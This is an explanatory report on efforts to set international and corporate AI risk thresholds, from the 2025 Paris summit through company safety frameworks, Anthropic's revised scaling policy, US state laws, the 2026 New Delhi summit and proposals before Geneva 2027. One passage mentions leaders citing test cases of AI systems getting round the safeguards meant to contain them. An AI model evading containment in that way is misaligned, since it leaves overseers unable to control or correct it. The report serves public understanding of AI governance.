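The official list of signatories has 58 countries, the European Union and the African Union Commission. Both Canada's version and the French presidency's translation, *Déclaration sur une intelligence artificielle durable et inclusive* (2025), include this list. Several reports gave 61 signatories, and the first list, in the French presidency's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025), has 73 entries. It lists Estonia twice, omits Cambodia and includes organisations such as the AI company Hugging Face. China signed, although it had not joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign.

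### Why the United States and Britain refused

Reuters reported that the US government gave no immediate reason, but Vice-President JD Vance's speech to the summit made its general position clear. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He argued that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, that restricting AI now would unfairly benefit established companies, and that international rules should foster the technology "rather than strangle it". His examples were the EU's rules on online content and data protection. *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, from the free-market think tank R Street Institute, praised the speech as a rejection of precautionary regulation in favour of letting people innovate without asking permission.

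The statement contained little regulation that Vance could object to. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* reports that the Americans disliked its emphasis on multilateralism and its references to inclusivity, diversity and the environment. A government that objected to this text would have been very unlikely to accept an international threshold for stopping development. But Vance's point about established companies is a weaker objection to thresholds, because a limit on the most advanced models would mainly restrict the companies that are already ahead.

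Britain's stated complaint was nearly the opposite, that the statement was too weak. A government spokesperson said the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security", according to CSIS. This fits what British officials were doing at the time. Their institute had just co-hosted the panel on thresholds, and Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, had said that losing control of advanced AI would be catastrophic. Herbie Bradley, a former employee of the institute, had told Transformer that the draft contained only platitudes, and that Britain should strongly consider refusing to sign if the Americans refused.

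Jeni Tennison of the non-profit Connected by Data questioned the official explanation. She said in Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit* that it was unclear whether Britain objected to a particular passage or wanted to stay on good terms with Donald Trump and American investors. Both motives may have played a part. The spokesperson did not specify which security questions the text should have covered, and Britain had not proposed a threshold of its own.

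### Why the agenda changed

Donald Trump's election victory can't have caused France to choose a broader agenda, because planning began before he won, although it may have discouraged anyone from adding thresholds later. In May 2024, six months before the US election, the Seoul ministers were already calling the next meeting the "AI Action Summit". The French Ministry for Europe and Foreign Affairs' *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists five themes (public service AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust in AI, and global governance) and dates the preparatory meetings from summer 2024.

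RUSI's *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, a commentary for a British defence think tank, cites a Times report during the summit that the US had demanded a statement without any reference to existential risk, AI's environmental impact or the United Nations. The signed statement still referred to the environment and the UN, but not to existential risk. The draft of 30 January, ten days after Trump took office, did not mention existential risk either, so the US demand could have caused the omission only if it came very early.

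France's economic aims explain more. The Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that French organisers hoped the summit would boost investment in Europe's AI sector. President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of investment in France, and Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, presented a €200 billion plan for Europe. Because France wanted to attract AI companies, it had a reason not to spend the summit discussing when those companies should stop.

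The guest list had also grown, from about 100 participants at Bletchley to more than 1,000 from over 100 countries in Paris, according to CSIS. Most of these countries have no frontier developer to regulate, so they gain less from a threshold for frontier models than from access to computing power, data and training. In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers said that people they had consulted around the world did not want to be "passive consumers" of AI. Kenya, Nigeria, Morocco, Chile and India were among the founders of the public-interest platform.

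According to a civil-society article published by the OECD, the summit's own public consultation had put "clear and enforceable red lines for advanced AI" among its priorities. Wider participation therefore does not by itself explain why thresholds disappeared.

Anne Bouverot, Macron's envoy for the summit, had dismissed catastrophic risks as "science fiction" and said there was no evidence for them, Transformer reported. Scientists disagreed about some of these risks, mainly because they had different expectations of how fast AI would advance. That disagreement is a better reason for caution about where to set a threshold than for dropping the subject, since a threshold imposes little burden if no model ever reaches it.

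France's choice of agenda, made well before the US election, seems the most likely main reason that the summit statement did not mention the attempt to set thresholds. The change of government in Washington seems to have made a late correction harder. The OECD's survey and panel both support another explanation, that risk is difficult to measure. That difficulty could explain a failure to agree on a number, but not the statement's silence about the attempt, because the signatories could have reported that the work was harder than expected and would continue.

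### Critics and defenders

In the RUSI commentary, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who had helped to grade the companies' safety policies in 2023, wrote that the organisers had all but removed risk from the main programme. Companies presented their safety frameworks, which were due at the same summit, in hotels around Paris, and discussion of the new International AI Safety Report took place in a back room. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group led by the physicist Max Tegmark, urged countries not to sign such a vague text. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called the summit a "missed opportunity", even though a firm threshold could one day stop his own company's work.

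Paris's defenders also had a reasonable case. Mike Bracken of the consultancy Public Digital told Computer Weekly that summits matter when they produce institutions and money, and that Paris had done so with a coalition on sustainability and a foundation for public-interest AI called Current AI. He thought these far more important than the communiqué. Bletchley and Seoul had produced more serious statements about danger, but the Seoul ministers' statement had led to no proposal. Australia signed in both Seoul and Paris, and its Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Australia signs Paris AI Action Summit statement* (2025) described the new text as building on the earlier ones.

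The argument that Paris was right to put present harms ahead of speculative ones is harder to defend. Gaia Marcus, director of the Ada Lovelace Institute, welcomed the public-interest projects but said the statement offered no tools to hold companies accountable for harm. On jobs and energy, the signatories mainly promised to study the problem. Ó hÉigeartaigh also found the discussion of current harms "notably muted".

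He did not want the next summit, in India, to add Bletchley's aims back to its agenda, because he expected a crowded agenda to produce weak results on every topic. He proposed a separate process for the most advanced models, which would include agreement on red lines. He thought the US might accept this because it would not require broad regulation, and that China might cooperate against criminals and other non-state actors, since no government wants them to have powerful AI. Some European officials told CSIS that they were instead considering asking for an end to the summits, and wanted to concentrate on the UN and other existing forums.

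## After Paris: company thresholds, New Delhi 2026 and plans for Geneva 2027

The companies' promise to publish safety frameworks by the Paris summit achieved more than the ministers' plan did. The Midas Project (2025), an American watchdog group, compared what each of the 16 original signatories had published by 10 February 2025 with the components of the promise and gave each company a letter grade. According to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, six companies had met the commitments, four had partly met them and six had fallen short.

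The commitments were easy to meet, but The Midas Project gave six companies an F, and Anthropic got the best grade, a B−. It found all the risk thresholds vague and incomplete. The grades are one group's opinion, but checking whether a company has published a framework takes little judgement.

By December 2025 twelve companies had published safety frameworks, including Magic and Nvidia, which had joined the commitments after the Seoul summit. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories with no framework: Inflection AI, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and all three Chinese companies (Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI). IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung's framework covered AI that runs on its devices. Researchers were still using the count of twelve in July 2026.

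Not all published frameworks contain limits. Of the twelve covered in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), nine have capability thresholds, nine have conditions for halting deployment and eight have conditions for halting development. So fewer than half of the 20 signatories had written down when they would stop developing a model, although all had promised to stop in the extreme case.

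### Can anyone compare the thresholds?

The Seoul ministers did not define "meaningfully assist" in their example about biological and chemical weapons. The company thresholds collected by METR show how differently the phrase can be interpreted.

| Company | Help with weapons that reaches the threshold |
|---|---|
| OpenAI ("High") | Meaningful help to novices in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021 |
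| Google DeepMind | Help to actors with low to medium resources that adds expected harm "at severe scale", compared with having no generative AI |
| Microsoft ("High") | Meaningful help to an expert with a new threat, or to a moderately skilled person with a known one |
| G42 | Enabling someone with introductory biology experience to develop a biological weapon, or helping to design much more damaging ones |

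Two of the four still use the word "meaningful". OpenAI and Google DeepMind compare a model with a base case in which no such models exist, so all the help it gives counts. A company that compared its new model with its rivals' current ones could release a long series of models, each only slightly more dangerous than the last, without ever reaching its threshold.

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, graded the twelve frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and treats risks, and how it governs this process. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent, and the median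 was 18 per cent. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54 per cent.

All twelve scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk they would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for decisions as important as a pause. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks work better as internal tools than as a way for outsiders to hold companies to account. They also acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field, that they judged whether a commitment was present and not how good it was, and that a document may not match what a company does. The criteria are strict, but the criticism of the wording doesn't depend on them, because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a commitment without knowing what would count as breaking it.

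Seven months later, *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) found that company thresholds were often impossible to compare or audit, partly because companies rely on their own private tests. Its clearest example is cyberattacks. OpenAI's threshold depends on what a model can do, such as automating an attack on a reasonably well-defended target from start to finish, while Google DeepMind's depends on how much harm would follow. The same model could therefore cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's. Anthropic had no cyber threshold. It had put off defining one in an earlier policy and then dropped the category, though it still tests for the capability.

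Anterola and colleagues propose expected harm as a common measure for misuse. It is the number of attempts a year, times the chance that each succeeds, times the harm per success. If criminals make 1,000 attempts at some attack each year, 1 in 100 succeeds and each success costs $1 million, the expected harm is $10 million. A model that doubles both the number of attempts and the success rate raises this to $40 million, adding $30 million. The researchers then adjust for how the company releases the model, since anyone can strip the safeguards from a model whose weights are public.

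The calculation is easy, but its inputs are poor. The paper starts from an estimate that cybercrime does $500 billion of damage worldwide each year, with a range from $100 billion to $1 trillion. A model that raised the damage by 1 per cent would therefore add between $1 billion and $10 billion. The paper presents its other cyber inputs as illustrations, and it finds the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support any number. It has more success with the automation of AI research, where it proposes a limit based on how fast AI progresses. This limit is compatible with the wording that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already use.

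### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

Anthropic's policy was the oldest of the frameworks and usually the best graded, so its revision mattered more than most. Earlier versions committed the company not to train or deploy a model without adequate safeguards, whatever competitors did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect from 24 February 2026, omits that commitment.

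The new policy lists both what Anthropic plans to do itself and what it recommends for the whole industry. For models that could help skilled teams create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic recommends that a developer make a strong argument that even well-resourced attackers could not misuse or steal the model. That would probably require security close to the second-highest of five levels defined by RAND, an American research organisation. Anthropic itself plans to extend protections at least as strong as its existing ones to more kinds of use, and to advise policymakers on the threat. It says it "cannot commit" to following the industry recommendations on its own.

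Anthropic's stated reason is a collective action problem, since the danger to society depends on what all developers do. It argues that if a careful company paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful company could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. The company says this has not yet happened but looks likely enough to prepare for. It also says it cannot yet specify in detail which tests would show that a model had passed a threshold. Anthropic (2026) had run into this difficulty two weeks earlier, when it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached a threshold for automating AI research but acknowledged that it was becoming hard to rule out with confidence that it had done so.

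The argument about competitors is serious, and Nate Soares had raised much the same problem at the time of Bletchley. But every developer can use it, and if they all do, none of them will stop. It is also an argument against the Seoul promise itself, which has no exception for competition.

Anthropic still commits to delay in two situations. If it has a clear lead in developing a highly capable model (one that could double the pace of AI progress), it will wait until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has the lead. If all its competitors at that level have strong safety measures, it will delay until its own are at least as good. Neither commitment applies if Anthropic and a rival are both close to such a model and the rival's safeguards are weak. In that kind of race, a promise to stop would require the greatest sacrifice and,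 if others followed, do the most good.

Anthropic promises more disclosure in place of the old commitment. Every three to six months it will publish a report on its models' risks, including those that are high in absolute terms, and explain whether the benefits justify them. If the case for going ahead rests largely on comparison with other developers, the board and an independent trust must approve the report. Outside reviewers must examine the report if it covers a highly capable model and the public version omits a lot. These procedures would help outsiders criticise a decision, but they do not determine it in advance.

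Anthropic revised the policy three times by the end of May 2026. Version 3.1 made explicit that the company remains free to pause even when the policy does not require it. Version 3.2 gave the trust more power over outside review, and version 3.3 redefined the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons. None of the published summaries of these changes mentions restoring the commitment to pause unilaterally.

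Anthropic seems to have kept to the Seoul provision on revisions but abandoned the central commitment, at least on paper. The text published by the UK and Republic of Korea governments lets companies revise their approach if they explain the change, and Anthropic explained this one at length. But companies also promised in Seoul not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. Anthropic's framework no longer contains that promise, since the company reserves the right to carry on because others are doing so. Anthropic has not, however, announced that it went ahead with a model whose risks it considered intolerable.

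Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or eliminated earlier commitments to pause near specified danger thresholds. The reviewers called this "moving the goalposts". Anthropic nevertheless came first again in the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), with a C+.

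In November 2026 Anthropic delayed its next frontier model by at least six weeks to improve safety and security. No threshold had triggered the delay, which *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) presented as voluntary.

### What the law requires

Legislators in Europe and the United States have meanwhile brought some safety frameworks under the law, but have mostly left companies to set the thresholds.

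The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but a company can use it to show that it complies with the AI Act. A signatory defines its own "systemic risk tiers" for each risk. The tiers must be measurable and based on what a model can do, and at least one must be a tier the model has not reached. The signatory may proceed only if it judges the risks acceptable under criteria that it also sets itself.

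California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework describing the "thresholds used by the large frontier developer" to judge whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also relies on frameworks that companies write. The version New York's legislature first passed would also have prohibited the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that prohibition.

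The laws do set training compute thresholds, which determine the models they cover. California and New York also define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. This definition specifies the severity for a risk threshold but not the probability, so a company still decides how likely such an event may be before it has to stop.

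Under SB 53, a company that ignores its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, although Stelling and colleagues point out that it is unclear what would count as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their promises but also to word them loosely, because a precise threshold is easier to violate.

A dispute over OpenAI shows how hard such cases may be to settle. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accuses OpenAI in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* of evading its own rules when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, in February 2026. OpenAI said it had complied. The group also objects more broadly that companies write the standards and judge whether they have met them, and the laws leave most of that arrangement in place.

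### New Delhi and the call for red lines

The fourth summit took place in New Delhi in the same month that Anthropic changed its policy. Around 90 countries and international organisations endorsed the New Delhi Declaration, including the United States, China and Britain. Most of it concerns access to AI, economic growth, skills and science. In the passage on security, the signatories call secure and trustworthy AI a foundation for public trust and economic benefit, and agree that understanding the security aspects better remains important. They recognise voluntary measures led by industry and take note of a shared collection of testing tools and benchmarks. The declaration does not mention thresholds or the unfinished plan from Seoul.

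The companies also made two new voluntary commitments in New Delhi, neither of which limits what they may build. They would share anonymised statistics on AI use, to help governments study its effects on jobs and skills, and they would improve the testing of models in more languages and cultural settings. Both could be useful, especially to countries whose languages the leading models handle badly.

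The United States, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier, signed the New Delhi Declaration even though the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, told the summit, "We totally reject global governance of AI." The government could do both because the Declaration is voluntary and creates no authority over anyone. Britain's signature is harder to reconcile with its complaint that the Paris text was too weak on national security, since the New Delhi text was hardly more demanding.

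Outside the summits, some people were asking for much more. In September 2025, during the high-level meetings of the UN General Assembly, more than 200 public figures launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had signed the Beijing statement, were among them. The signatories asked governments to agree on clear and verifiable red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The call left the most difficult part, choosing the lines, for governments to do later, which made it easier to sign than the Beijing list.

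By early December 2026, with less than four weeks to go, governments had reached no such agreement. On 24 November the UN secretary-general had proposed a later target, urging countries to establish safeguards within a year, according to Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026).

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which held its first full meeting in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue was designed for sharing experience and discussing cooperation, not for producing red lines, and it has no mandate to negotiate limits. It includes every UN member, a format China has long preferred to smaller groups. Wider membership does not remove the disagreement between the United States and China, which have the most advanced developers, and Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals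 a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes that disagreement as growing.

### New proposals before Geneva

Governments returned to dangerous capabilities on 21 September 2026, when a group of leaders issued a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The leaders cited recent cases of AI systems getting round the safeguards meant to contain them during testing. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission backed mandatory testing of frontier models and a possible international oversight body. This goes well beyond the summit texts, in which testing is voluntary. For a mandatory test to keep a model off the market, someone would have to set a pass mark.

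At a meeting in Paris on 9 November, governments, researchers and large AI companies agreed to a softer version, pledging to test the most powerful models for dangerous capabilities and to share warnings about serious incidents (Teige, 2026, *Finland's AI Safety Push*).

Washington preferred to deal with the companies directly. In June President Trump ordered a group led by the National Security Agency to design a system under which developers would give the government access to models up to thirty days before release (De Mooy, 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). In September Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Officials could learn from access and audits that a model is dangerous, but neither measure by itself obliges anyone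 to hold it back. The White House also set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, so it is willing to deal with Beijing on particular dangers even though it rejects global governance.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made the most direct proposal for common limits. He suggested that developers agree on shared capability limits and not cross them until they can understand and monitor AI behaviour to a specified standard. According to *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises* (Fauchet, 2026), Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, quickly endorsed the idea. In Seoul each company had kept the right to set its own thresholds, whereas Pachocki's plan would apply the same limits to all of them. This would answer Anthropic's worry about stopping alone, provided that every serious competitor joined and the companies could check one another's compliance.

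Fauchet doubts that they would, because whoever ignores voluntary limits gains an advantage, and he wants a global agreement. He points out that no country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. That is encouraging about restraint in general, but those countries refrained from using a weapon, while a capability limit would require developers not to build something. Amodei favors legislation instead. He calls halting AI development infeasible and undesirable, and proposes legal speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, along with risk assessments, audits and evaluators working inside companies. He also writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible, but he doesn't say what evidence would persuade it.

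None of the governments' proposals specifies a capability or a level of risk at which development must stop. The governments' next chance to agree on one at a summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027. The date falls within the year that the UN secretary-general has asked for. Switzerland, the host, signed the Seoul ministers' plan to identify thresholds.
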